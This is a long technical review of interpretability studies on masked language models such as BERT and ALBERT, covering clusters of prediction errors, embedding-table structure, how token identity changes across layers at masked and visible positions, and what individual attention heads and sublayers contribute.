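The small clusters from the fully trained model include compass directions, types of travel path, words for how often something happens, and pairs of opposites. Larger ones contain the twelve months, the ordinals up to "22nd", the numbers below 25, and a set of mainly Russian names. Tzach and colleagues expect that swapping two members of a cluster will keep a sentence grammatical and often preserve its meaning. The claim about grammar is more convincing, because replacing "north" with "south", or one month with another, changes the sentence's meaning.

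Many tokens in the same cluster are not directly linked to each other. For every 100 correct guesses of "may", the model guessed "can" about 22 times, "february" 7 times and "january" 6 times. The other nine months each fell below the threshold, so they share a cluster with "may" only through chains of other tokens. "Can" is connected to the months in the same way. Meaning can shift along these chains, which is how "produce" ended up in the same cluster as "promote", and "designed" in the same cluster as "founded".

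Rare tokens cause a different problem, because a single wrong guess can pass the threshold. The model guessed "biologist" correctly only 8 times, so one wrong guess scores 0.125. All 14 wrong guesses for "biologist" pass, including "was", "and", "botanist" and "chemist". Requiring links in both directions removes the common words, since the model would also have to guess "biologist" in place of "was" more than once for every 20 times it guessed "was" correctly. But two rare words can still be linked if the model guessed each of them once in place of the other.

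This probably affects most of the vocabulary. If a paragraph has about 100 tokens, 30 passes test each occurrence 0.3 times on average, so a token that occurs 100 times gets about 30 tests. At typical accuracies, fewer than 20 of those tests will produce a correct guess, so one stray guess is enough to pass the threshold. In the similar validation set that Rosner and colleagues used, about two thirds of the tokens occurred no more than 100 times.

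### Block 2 and block 6 compared

Tzach and colleagues repeated the clustering on the small BERT-6 at block 6 and, with a trained readout, at block 2 to see how the clusters change with depth. They report the APT values and the numbers of single-token clusters given below. The other figures follow from their published lists of cluster sizes.

| | Block 2 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token clusters | 13,216 | 16,523 |
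| Tokens in larger clusters | 2,152 | 2,787 |
| All tokens that passed the accuracy filter | 15,368 | 19,310 |
| Single tokens as a share of these | 86.0% | 85.6% |
| Average size of the larger clusters | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Size of the largest cluster | 136 | 276 |
| Mean APT of single tokens | 0.327 | 0.483 |
| Mean APT of tokens in larger clusters | 0.285 | 0.378 |

Block 6 has more single tokens than block 2, but their share is practically the same. At block 2's share of 86.0%, block 6 would have had about 16,600 single tokens, slightly more than it actually had, so the whole increase comes from the 3,942 additional tokens that passed the accuracy filter. Tzach and colleagues treat the increase as a sign of better quality, because in their scheme a perfect model would produce only single tokens and a meaningless one would put everything into one large cluster. The increase does reflect a real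 improvement in accuracy, but it isn't separate evidence about the clusters. The larger clusters didn't shrink either, and the biggest one doubled in size.

The procedure removes many of the worst errors, so the equal shares don't prove that the errors are equally good at both depths. If block 2 answers "the" more often than the right token, the procedure drops that token's row. If "the" is a frequent wrong answer but still less frequent than the right token, the link usually fails in the other direction. Gupta and colleagues found that such default guesses are common in the early layers of next-word models, and a study of sharpening should count them.

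Dividing by the diagonal has the opposite effect, making links easier to form at block 2. The tokens that passed the filter had a mean APT of about 0.32 at block 2 and 0.47 at block 6. For an average token, a wrong guess therefore had to appear in more than 1.6% of tests at block 2, but more than 2.3% at block 6, to pass the threshold. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

Some evidence for sharpening remains. The gap in APT between single and clustered tokens grows from 0.04 to 0.105, or from 15% to 28% in relative terms. Later blocks seem to help the model most with tokens it doesn't regularly confuse with others. But APT measures how often the model is right, not how sensible its errors are.

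The example clusters are more relevant, and those from block 2 look looser. One groups "#" with "set", and another consists of four apparently random letters. "100" and "200" appear among the small numbers, and "ferdinand" among mostly American names. The months are grouped with "can" and "would", whereas at block 6 of the same model the twelve months form their own cluster. However, Tzach and colleagues chose notable examples rather than a random sample. The fully trained model, which is the most accurate, also puts "can" with the months, so a stray word is not a reliable sign of a weaker model.

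They also ranked each token's most frequent wrong guesses without clustering, and reported that sensible substitutes were much less common near the top of these lists at block 2. This is the most direct evidence for their claim, but they give no figures for it. The result fits the finding that BERT-base's guesses match the right part of speech more often as depth increases, with most of the increase in the lower layers.

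A better test would follow the same masked tokens through all six blocks and score each wrong guess on whether it has the right part of speech and a related meaning, according to an outside source such as WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. The average score per wrong guess at each block would show whether errors become more sensible with depth, regardless of changes in accuracy.

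### Clusters in the embedding table

Tzach and colleagues also looked for clusters in the embedding table of the fully trained model. They measured the cosine similarity between every pair of token vectors. Most similarities are around 0.45, and the distribution falls off smoothly on both sides, so there is no obvious threshold for linking tokens. They therefore linked each token to the $q$ tokens most similar to it, again keeping only mutual links.

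With $q = 4$, the two largest clusters had almost 700 tokens each, and words as different as "attack", "unable" and "similar" shared a cluster. The largest cluster had 164 tokens with $q = 3$ and 44 with $q = 2$. Some clusters made sense, but seven of the months were in one cluster and the rest were scattered over others. Many clusters also mixed inflections of a word, which can't usually replace each other in a sentence. Tzach and colleagues take this as evidence that the blocks add much of the higher-order structure, though they also call the embedding layer a significant first step.

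The two kinds of graph differ too much for this comparison. Every token in the embedding graph starts with exactly $q$ connections, even if nothing is particularly close to it, while a token in the confusion graph can start with none. The embedding graph also covers about 29,500 tokens, some 6,300 more than the confusion graph, which excludes tokens that the model predicted badly. The confusion graph's larger number of single tokens (20,460 compared with 13,397 at $q = 2$) is therefore not surprising.

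The confusion clusters also lack inflections partly because of how the test works. The model's guess is likely to fit the gap grammatically, so the model will rarely guess "designing" where the sentence needs "designed". Cosine similarity compares words outside a sentence, so grammatical fit doesn't affect it.

The ranked lists allow a fairer comparison, because neither list depends on clustering. These are the leading entries for six tokens in the fully trained model (some of the wrong guesses for "biologist" and "electricity" are tied):

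| Token | Most frequent wrong guesses | Most similar embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| north | south, east, west | south, east, west |
| 15th | 17th, 16th, 14th | 14th, 16th, 17th |
| may | can, february, january | june, april, might |
| biologist | botanist, chemist, physicist | geologist, botanist, biology |
| designed | developed, built, used | designing, redesigned, designs |
| electricity | energy, heat, cooling | electrical, electrified, electrically |

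For "north" and "15th", the same three words appear in both columns. The embedding table evidently already groups directions, ordinals, months and scientific professions. The columns differ most clearly in the last two rows, where the embedding table favours words with the same stem.

Even this difference may depend on the vocabulary. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, examined the input embeddings of six newer models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. The closest neighbours of a word such as "run" were mostly the same word, capitalised or preceded by a space or punctuation mark. Inflections may rank highest in BERT only because its lower-case vocabulary has no such variants.

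The embedding table and the wrong guesses are not independent either, because BERT uses the same table at the output. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the vectors of two tokens, $b_i$ and $b_j$ their biases, and $x'$ the normalised state in the prediction head, the difference between their scores is

$$s_i - s_j = x' \cdot (w_i - w_j) + b_i - b_j$$

When two tokens have nearly equal embedding vectors, almost any hidden state contributes about the same amount to both scores, which makes the tokens hard for the model to distinguish. Some of the clusters of wrong guesses could therefore come from the embedding table.

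Training may also shape a shared table mainly for its role at the output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the next-word model OLMo-1B, one with a shared table and one with separate input and output tables. After a linear alignment, the shared table had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output table and 0.53 with the separate input table. Scaling up the training signal from the input side reduced this bias. If BERT behaves the same way, its "embedding" clusters already reflect a good deal of output prediction.

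Showing that structure arises after the embeddings requires the same method at every depth, so a difference between two graphs built by such different rules can't show it. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) came closer to using one method throughout in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. They sorted the hidden states of about 210,000 word occurrences from news text into 1,000 clusters at the embedding layer and at each of BERT-base's 12 layers. They counted a cluster as matching a known category if at least 90% of its words belonged to it.

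Clusters based on shared letter strings were most common at the embedding layer, and grammatical categories appeared mainly in the middle and higher layers. But clusters matched WordNet's meaning-based categories best at the embedding and lower layers, and the match declined after the middle layers. The lower-layer clusters included family relations and directions in space. So grammatical structure seems to grow with depth, but some of the groups that Tzach and colleagues present as products of the later blocks are there from the start. All the words in this test were visible, however, so it doesn't show what BERT's layers encode about a hidden word.

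*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) also found a good deal of structure in the input embeddings. The researchers clustered the embeddings of 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", and compared the clusters with categories from classic psychology experiments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, input embeddings scored about 0.45 on average across more than 40 language models. The best hidden layer of each model scored about 0.55, though choosing the best of many layers slightly favours the hidden layers.

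The embedding table can encode which words are similar, but not which one belongs at a particular masked position. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), the hidden states at masked positions formed a separate cluster in the first layer of a masked language model, then moved apart in later layers.

### The transplanted embedding layer

Tzach and colleagues also changed the embeddings directly by freezing the 12-block BERT's embedding layer inside BERT-6. Mean APT fell, which they take as a sign that the embedding layer isn't independent of the rest of the model.

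That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment changes both where the embeddings come from and whether they can adapt. A useful control would freeze BERT-6's own trained embeddings and train new blocks on them. If accuracy fell just as far, the cause would be freezing the embeddings rather than taking them from a deeper model. If the model used the same table for input and output, as is usual, freezing the embeddings also froze most of the prediction head. Tzach and colleagues don't give the size of the drop or say how they handled the output table.

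Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, started a six-block model with the weights of every second layer of the 12-block BERT and then trained it further. Starting from random weights instead lowered its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, by 3.69 points from 77.0. This suggests that a shallower model can benefit from a deeper BERT's weights if training can adjust them, though the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the embeddings.

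In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) ran a cleaner test with next-word models of up to 500 million parameters. Bochkov drew each token as an image, turned the pixels into a vector, and froze these vectors throughout training, so they describe what a token looks like but contain nothing learned about its meaning. The largest model's training loss was nearly identical to that of a matched model with ordinary trainable embeddings. A smaller model learned even with vectors made from random pixels, though five to ten times more slowly.

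Bochkov also reports that frozen embeddings did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, with 22.3% against 11.4%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so this is not evidence of better reasoning. The loss curves are more informative, because they show that the rest of a model can learn to predict text without any learned meaning in its input vectors. However, they don't show that BERT's blocks learn all of this meaning when the embedding table can learn some of it too.

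## Masked positions and visible positions compared

Every masked position starts without information about the missing word, so a curve of accuracy by depth shows how many layers the model needs to predict it. At a visible position, the model already has a word, usually the right one, and the curve shows whether that word stays readable in later layers. *Less is More* (2025), a study of the geometry of hidden states, treats the two kinds of state separately.

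Predicting a hidden word is much harder than repeating a visible one. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, tracked both abilities while they trained ALBERT, a variant of BERT whose blocks all share one set of weights. The model took longer to learn to predict masked words than to reproduce visible ones, and its predictions were less accurate. It learned the word classes in a similar order for both tasks, from determiners and prepositions to proper nouns.

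Scores that pool masked and visible positions can be misleading. In *Mask More and Mask Later*, Liao, Thulke and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict 40% of the tokens in each text. Perplexity was 15.6 when [MASK] replaced all of these tokens, but 7.1 when a fifth of them stayed unchanged. If a model copied the unchanged tokens perfectly and did no better on the others, its perplexity would be $15.6^{0.8} \approx 9.0$. Copying could therefore explain most of the improvement, and the extra visible context may explain the rest. But in their second design, replaced tokens were the easiest to predict, which Liao and colleagues call surprising and do not explain.

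### What the training rewards at a visible position

At layer 0, copying a visible token helps only if the token is common enough. A full model can also use the context, so whether copying helps depends on $p(v \mid c)$, the probability that the token $v$ belongs in the context $c$. At a visible position that counts towards the training loss, the odds that $v$ is the original token are $p(v \mid c)$ to $1/30{,}522$.

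A word with a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in its context is still about three times as likely to be the original as a replacement. In "my dog is apple", where "apple" might have a one-in-a-million chance, the odds are about 33 to 1 that it is a replacement. A well-trained model should therefore repeat almost every word of ordinary text and correct only those that are very unlikely in context.

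*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* also argues that, on ordinary text, BERT should behave mostly as an auto-encoder, a network that reproduces its input. Models trained only on [MASK] positions are not trained to reproduce visible words, because their loss ignores visible positions. BERT's results for visible words may therefore not apply to these models.

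### Reading visible words with BERT's own head

In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020), Kao, Wu and colleagues applied the direct readout to unmasked sentences and counted how often the top guess at each position matched the input token. In most of the BERT and ALBERT models, accuracy was above 80% at the intermediate layers, although the head had been trained only on last-layer states. The exceptions were the embedding layer and BERT-large. The results were similar for film reviews, sentence pairs and reading-comprehension passages, and adapting a model to one of these tasks affected only its last few layers.

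One of the film reviews read "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements." The table lists the head's errors on it at selected layers of a 12-block BERT. The last column is a count of correct tokens that treats "bittersweet" as three tokens, as the partial errors suggest:

| Layer | Errors | Correct tokens out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "it" became "##nington", the apostrophe "##me", "and" "##trix", and "of" "##fine" | 9 |
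| 1 | the apostrophe became "##me", "and" became "##ckle", and the full stop became a comma | 10 |
| 3 | the apostrophe became "was" | 12 |
| 6 | the apostrophe and the "s" both became "was" | 11 |
| 8 | none | 13 |
| 10 | the middle piece of "bittersweet" became "soul" | 12 |
| 12 | "it" became a full stop, and "bittersweet" became "sadseet" | 10 |

The errors at layer 0 are unrelated fragments, while those at later layers, such as "was" and "sad", look like guesses from context.

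Weight tying may partly explain the high accuracy. A token's input vector is also its output vector, so a state that stays close to it should give that token a high score. However, layer 0 is one of the hardest layers to decode, although by this reasoning it should be the easiest. This may be because the head's dense transform was trained on last-layer states.

High accuracy at visible positions is weak evidence of predictive ability. A model whose blocks left every state unchanged would keep its layer-0 score through the final layer without using any context.

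### Information about a token in a six-layer model

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov studied how much a hidden state reveals about its token at each depth, without using a prediction head. They trained three copies of a six-layer network, one each on masked-word prediction, next-word prediction and translation, using the same English training text and starting weights.

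For each layer, they gathered the states of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters of similar states. They then calculated the mutual information between the token $T$ and the cluster $C$:

$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

This is the number of bits that the cluster reveals about the token. If all 1,000 tokens were equally common and every cluster contained only one of them, the result would be about 10 bits. If every cluster were an even mixture of two tokens, it would be 9.

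In the masked model, information about a visible token decreased through the lower layers and then recovered in the top two. In the next-word model it decreased throughout, and in the translation model it decreased only slightly. Voita and colleagues concluded that a masked model has two stages. In the first, context encoding, a state takes in information about its surroundings and loses some of the information about its own token's identity. In the second, token reconstruction, the state recovers that information.

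At positions where a random token had replaced the original, information about the replacement fell with depth, while information about the original grew. This is the strongest evidence that the model uses context at visible positions, because the starting state at these positions contains no information about the original token.

Voita and colleagues note that mutual information is difficult to estimate from a finite sample when states have hundreds of dimensions. The method also covers only common tokens. Clustering mostly reflects the directions in which states differ most, so a token's identity could remain in a less prominent direction and still seem to disappear.

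To check the result, they mixed 1,000 occurrences of a word with 9,000 occurrences of similar words, such as "is" with "are", "was" and "were". They then measured how often a state's closest neighbours were occurrences of the same word, which would happen 10% of the time by chance. The curves closely resembled those for mutual information. The result is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the clustering, but this check also relies on overall distance, so it could miss the same hidden information.

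Their pictures of these four verbs also include masked positions. In the first layer, the masked states form a separate cluster. This cluster breaks up in deeper layers, and the states become distinguishable by verb.

Voita and colleagues compared how much the states of rare and common tokens change between neighbouring layers. They used a form of canonical correlation analysis that treats two sets of states as identical if a linear map turns one into the other. In the next-word and translation models, common tokens generally changed more than rare ones. In the masked model, rare tokens changed more during the later stage. They suggest that recovering a specific word from a general state is harder when the word is rare. All three models read the same text, so the pattern probably comes from the training task and not from how the researchers grouped the tokens.

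### How blocks can seem to change both little and a lot

Kao and colleagues concluded that each layer doesn't change its input much. Yom Din and colleagues concluded the opposite for BERT-large, because they found that an early state was a very poor substitute for a later one. Differences between the studies' conditions explain most of this conflict.

Yom Din and colleagues recorded only [MASK] positions, where the state has to change for the model to predict anything. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers* gives a direct comparison within BERT-base. The study splits the output of each attention step, including the residual connection and normalisation, into a part from other positions and a part from the position itself, and compares their lengths:

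$$r = \frac{\lVert \text{context part} \rVert}{\lVert \text{context part} \rVert + \lVert \text{own part} \rVert}$$

The average share was only 18.8%, so attention mostly preserves what is already there. In the middle and deep layers, the share was 19% to 30% at [MASK] positions, compared with 15% to 20% overall. The difference is moderate and the measure excludes the feed-forward networks, so the type of position is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

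The two teams also measured different things. Yom Din and colleagues used $r^2$, which penalises any change in the numbers. Suppose a block added 2 to a coordinate whose variance is 1, in every state. Using the old value for the new one would give

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{2^2}{1} = -3$$

although the states would still distinguish words exactly as before. Kao and colleagues only needed the right token to keep the highest score, which can happen even if the state moves a long way.

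Finally, the poor fit comes from BERT-large, the model whose visible words Kao and colleagues could not decode well. Its own head decodes its early layers poorly at both masked and visible positions. In BERT-base, the head decodes visible words well at most layers, and Aoyama and Schneider found that its accuracy at masked positions rises steadily. "Layers change the input little" is therefore a fair description of visible positions in BERT-base and ALBERT, if it means that the word can still be decoded.

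The difference in BERT-large remains unexplained. Kao and colleagues point out that residual connections and normalisation can't be the reason, because BERT-base has them too. Heavier mixing of context is also an unlikely cause, since the average context share in BERT-large is only about 15%. Depth alone doesn't explain it either. ALBERT-large also has 24 blocks, and Kao and colleagues could read it well, although its shared weights may keep the states in a similar form from layer to layer. A mapped readout at visible positions would show whether BERT-large still holds the words in a form its head can't use.

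A readout fitted at masked positions may not work at visible ones, and vice versa. In *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) counted how many directions it takes to capture 90% of the variation in the states of RoBERTa-base, a 12-block model similar to BERT. For [MASK] states, the number rose with depth. Texts containing [MASK] also used more directions than the same texts without it, especially in the deeper layers. Meng and colleagues conclude that the model reserves some directions for [MASK]. A readout fitted only on masked states could therefore rely on directions that visible tokens hardly use.

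### Later tests of the two stages

Studies of visible tokens in BERT-base do not show the late recovery. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to match each hidden state from 408 sentence pairs to the right input vector from the same pair. Matching the unchanged states worked well up to layer 4 and then became steadily worse. With a fitted linear map, matching still succeeded for 93% of tokens at the last layer.

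The test is fairly easy, because each state had only about 58 candidates on average. Even so, the result suggests that much of the apparent forgetting is a change in how a word's identity is encoded. If a linear map can find that identity at every layer, the later layers may be making it more prominent instead of rebuilding it from context.

Brunner and colleagues also estimated how much each input token affects each state by measuring the state's sensitivity to small changes in the input. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last. After the last layer, the other 57 or so tokens would average only about 1.6% each, which helps explain how a state can draw mostly on context and still identify its word.

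Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a 12-block BERT adapted to judge film reviews, in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*. In their example, the state for "ashamed" was closest to the vocabulary vector for "ashamed" up to layer 9. That vector ranked second at layer 10 and was no longer in the top five by layer 11.

Neither study rules out a reconstruction stage. Conti and colleagues used a model that no longer had to predict words, so its last layers did not need to restore them. Brunner and colleagues used the original BERT, which was also trained to judge whether one passage follows another, and they suspect that this second task altered the last layer. Both studies also compared untransformed states with the input vectors, whereas BERT's prediction head transforms a state before comparing it with those vectors. The head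 could therefore recover a word from a state that is not close to the word's input vector. Kao and colleagues avoided this problem when they decoded a film review, and accuracy also fell after layer 9, but the review was a single sentence.

Speech models provide better evidence that the training task matters. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) examined wav2vec 2.0, which learns to identify hidden stretches of audio. Through the layers, its states became less similar to the input features and then more similar again, except in the last two layers. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) found that this return was clearest in models that learn to recover the input features and less clear in those that learn to recover an intermediate layer. The states hardly changed in an untrained network, so the architecture alone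 does not produce the pattern.

*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) adds that similarity to the input falls through all the layers in models that learn from text or images, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. This fits the idea that a model returns to its input when its training target resembles that input. data2vec fits less well, because its target combines its own top layers, yet its states still return towards the input before a final drop. The models also differ in ways other than their targets.

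Evidence from geometry is weaker. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) measured the dimension of hidden states in masked protein models, meaning the number of independent directions in which neighbouring states vary. The dimension peaked in the first third of the network and returned close to its input value at the end, which the study attributes to masked training. But it also ended close to its input value in iGPT image models, which predict the next pixel. Two sets of states can also have the same dimension without containing the same information.

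Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, saw something like the two stages in three-block networks trained to fill in hidden squares on boards that contained simple objects. The states of related tokens converged in the middle of the network and then separated again. Manipulating these shared states changed the predictions, so the network does use them. This supports the idea of a general representation followed by a specific one, though a board with about 20 kinds of token is far simpler than English.

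The account needs to change for masked positions, because there is no visible word to lose information about. Liao and colleagues applied Voita and colleagues' estimate to the [MASK] positions of a 24-layer BERT. Most of the information about the missing token appeared within the first few layers, and the rest built up gradually.

This early rise in information can come well before a rise in accuracy. Suppose the first layers narrow 1,000 equally likely words down to ten. This supplies $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ of the roughly 10 bits needed to identify the word, about two thirds of the information, but the best guess is still right only 10% of the time.

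Liao and colleagues also built models that process only the visible words through most of the network and add the [MASK] vectors for the last two layers. After the first of these layers, the masked states held about as much information about the missing tokens as the last layer of the ordinary BERT. Most of the work of encoding context can evidently take place at visible positions, with the information transferred quickly to the masked positions at the end. These models predicted less well overall, however, with a perplexity of 9.3 to 9.5, compared with 7.8 for the ordinary BERT. In an ordinary BERT, the two processes happen at the same time, so layers where the masked curve is flat may still be doing useful work on the surrounding words.

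## What attention heads, sublayers and whole blocks contribute

A curve of accuracy by depth shows where a missing word becomes readable, but not which part of the model made it so. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-block next-word model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The correct next word, C, might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and rank first at the last layer. But some part of the model has to detect that A and B have occurred before, and this could happen at layer 2 or 3, before C appears among the top candidates. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such readings for non-experts, adds that information the later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

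To find out what a component contributes, researchers have to change it and measure what happens. Let $S_\ell$ be the accuracy read after block $\ell$, and $S_L^{(-m)}$ the accuracy at the last layer with block $m$ switched off. The gain at block $m$ and the effect of removing it are then

$$\text{gain}_m = S_m - S_{m-1}, \qquad \text{effect}_m = S_L - S_L^{(-m)}$$

Suppose that block 2 moves the clue "doors" to a masked position and block 5 uses it to predict "garage". In a direct readout, the whole gain would probably appear at block 5, but switching off either block would prevent the correct prediction.

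Removing a component can understate or overstate its importance. If two heads carry the same information, switching off only one doesn't change the prediction, even though the prediction depends on that information. Removing a block can make it seem more important than it is, because later blocks then receive states unlike any in training and may fail for that reason alone.

### Attention heads in the last block of BERT-6

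Rosner and colleagues studied the twelve attention heads in block 6 of BERT-6. They froze the model up to that point and trained a new two-layer prediction head on the 768 numbers that the attention step produces, 64 from each attention head. Without retraining the prediction head, they then silenced some attention heads by cutting their connections to it.

The table gives their averages. The last column is calculated from the others and counts tokens the model never predicted correctly as zero.

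| Attention heads kept | Tokens predicted correctly at least once | APT of those tokens | Mean APT over all 28,273 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,507 | 0.043 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 9,867 | 0.093 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 18,061 | 0.209 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 23,188 | 0.365 | 0.30 |

Rosner and colleagues also report the share of guesses that were right, which is nearly the same as accuracy over occurrences. It was about 61% with twelve heads and 18% with one. A single head therefore gets a fair number of common tokens right but hardly any rare ones.

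The heads do much better together than their separate scores would suggest. Twelve times the mean single-head score is about 0.064, less than a quarter of the 0.30 they reach together. For 13,243 tokens, at least one head could make the correct prediction alone. Nearly 10,000 others became predictable only when the heads were combined.

This can happen because the prediction head adds up evidence from all its inputs. Imagine that the missing word is "north" and that two attention heads contribute these scores:

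| | north | south | west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Head B | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Head A alone would predict "south" and head B alone "west", but their summed scores are highest for "north". Real scores don't add up exactly if the prediction head has a nonlinear step between its two layers, as BERT's does, but two heads together can still produce a prediction that neither would produce alone.

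Rosner and colleagues describe the division of tokens among heads as spontaneous symmetry breaking, a term from physics for a system that settles into one of several equivalent states. The heads start with different random weights and come to specialise in different tokens, though nothing in the training assigns particular tokens to particular heads. If the heads all started with the same weights and training involved no randomness, they would stay identical.

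However, one of their results makes individual attention heads look less important. For groups of up to 64 numbers, the score was almost the same whether the numbers came from one head or were chosen at random from all twelve. If each head had a distinct role, 64 numbers from the same head should behave differently from 64 random ones. The score therefore seems to depend mainly on how many numbers the prediction head receives.

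### Silencing an input and removing a head

Silencing eleven of the twelve heads cut mean APT from 0.30 to 0.005 in Rosner and colleagues' test, where the new prediction head receives only the attention output. Removing those heads from BERT-6 itself would probably lower APT much less, because the intact model's residual connection adds the attention output to the state from block 5. Tzach and colleagues obtained a mean APT of 0.284 from that state.

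The prediction head also learned to use all 768 numbers at once, so an input with 704 of them missing is unlike anything in its training. A new prediction head trained on one attention head's 64 numbers would probably score higher than 0.005, so the low score is partly due to the mismatch between the original prediction head and this input.

On the other hand, the test can overstate an attention head's contribution. A head in block 6 computes its output from the states that block 5 produced, including the state at the masked position. If those states already identify the missing word, the head can pass that information on. A correct prediction shows that the head's output contains the information, but earlier blocks may have computed it.

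A direct test would be to switch off each head in the running model and record the change in APT for every token. Jedryszek and Crook did something similar for one prediction in a small protein model. Rosner and colleagues tested only the last block's heads in detail, in one trained model. They mention that heads become more specialised in later blocks, but give no figures.

### What a single number can predict

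When only one of the 768 numbers is left, the average APT of 0.405 covers only about 3.7 tokens. Rosner and colleagues compare this average with the 0.27 that random guessing among those tokens would give.

The sum of the APTs is easier to interpret than their average. If a model's guesses don't depend on the context, the APT of each token is simply the probability $p_v$ of guessing it, and therefore

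$$\sum_v \text{APT}_v = \sum_v p_v = 1$$

A sum above 1 shows that the guesses use some information about the missing word. The sum is roughly $3.7 \times 0.405 \approx 1.5$ for a single number, about 1.9 for two numbers, about 150 for one head and about 8,500 for all twelve heads. A single number therefore carries only a little information.

As they kept more numbers, average APT fell until there were about twelve, then rose. Their explanation is that having more tokens to choose from first lowers the score expected by chance, and later the benefit of using the numbers together outweighs this. But the average covers only tokens that the model got right at least once, and that group keeps growing. From one number to two, average APT fell from 0.405 to 0.233 while the sum rose, so the fall doesn't mean that the model became worse at prediction.

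One number can select among several tokens because, in a one-layer prediction head, each token's score is a straight line, $s_v = w_v x + b_v$, where $x$ is the remaining number. Any token whose line is the highest over some range of $x$ can be predicted. Without the biases $b_v$, only two tokens could be predicted, one for positive $x$ and one for negative $x$.

Rosner and colleagues used this geometry to analyse a task with 64 labels instead of 30,522 tokens. They counted how many labels could win for some possible input and compared this limit with how many the model got right. With one number, the model came close to the limit, getting about 4.5 labels right at least once. With two or four, it fell further short. Training hardly changed the limit, but mainly moved the inputs for each label into the range where that label wins.

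### How much attention mixes in

Research on attention often relies on attention weights, which give the impression that a token's state consists almost entirely of information from other tokens. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* shows how much this changes when the calculation includes the rest of the attention step. The table gives the average share that comes from other positions:

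| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| The above and the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The above and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The residual connection makes the biggest difference because it adds the old state at full length, while the attention output is much shorter. The output is short partly because the attention matrices shrink a typical input to about 0.88 of its length in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large. Attention also tends to give large weights to common tokens whose vectors are short, so much of the weight has little effect. In the smallest BERT model, the matrices instead lengthen the vectors, and the context share is 37%.

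The study suggests this may explain why earlier researchers could remove many heads' attention patterns, or make them uniform, with almost no loss of performance on practical tasks. The explanation is plausible, but a short vector can still determine a prediction. At a masked position, all information specific to the missing word has to come from the context, even if the context contributes little to the overall vector.

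Small changes in each block also add up. If each of BERT-base's twelve blocks kept 81.2% of the previous state and replaced the rest, only $0.812^{12} \approx 8\%$ of the original would remain at the end. This estimate is rough because vector lengths don't combine so simply and the calculation ignores the feed-forward networks, but it is close to the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues estimated with a different method.

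### Replacing a sublayer with a matrix

Yom Din and colleagues tested how much of each sublayer's work a simple linear map could do. They fitted a matrix $A_m$ to predict the output of the attention step in block $m$ from the normalised state at the same position, then used it in place of attention:

$$\operatorname{Attn}_m(\operatorname{LN}(H))_i \;\approx\; A_m \operatorname{LN}(h_i)$$

They did this in every block above a chosen layer, which cut the position off from all other tokens after that layer. In separate tests, they replaced the feed-forward networks or the normalisation steps in the same way and left attention in place. They scored each version by how often its top prediction matched the intact model's.

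Of the sublayer types, replacing attention did the least harm. From about layer 7 of 24, replacing any one type of sublayer worked better than replacing whole blocks with a single matrix. Yom Din and colleagues suggest that the model often finishes collecting context in its early layers, and later attention adds important information only in more delicate cases.

This doesn't show that attention is less important than the other sublayers. Replacing the feed-forward networks introduces errors into the states at all positions, and attention then mixes these errors. Replacing attention avoids this because the position then receives nothing from the others. Yom Din and colleagues suggest that replacing the other sublayers may gradually damage attention.

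The test covered only GPT-2, which predicts from a position that starts with a real token. The result may not hold for masked positions in BERT, which depend on attention for any information about the missing word. How early BERT could do without attention is an open question that the same method could answer.

For BERT-large, Yom Din and colleagues tested how many whole blocks the model could skip. They stopped at the first layer where the top prediction was far enough ahead of the runner-up, and took that prediction as the answer. While matching the full model's top prediction 95% of the time, the mapped readout could skip an average of 4.8 of the 24 blocks, and the direct readout could skip 3.5. So for many words, a single matrix can replace the last few blocks. Harder words may still need those blocks, and the method lets the model continue for them.

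### Running blocks twice

Kao and colleagues extended BERT-base from 12 blocks to 15 by inserting a copy of each of the first three blocks directly after the original. In ALBERT, whose blocks share weights, they ran the shared block more times.

Without further training, most of the extended models could still reproduce the words of a sentence with high accuracy. ALBERT-large, which normally has 24 blocks, was still about 80% accurate with 50. The main exception was ALBERT-xxlarge. Kao and colleagues conclude that a few extra copies may not change a model's behaviour.

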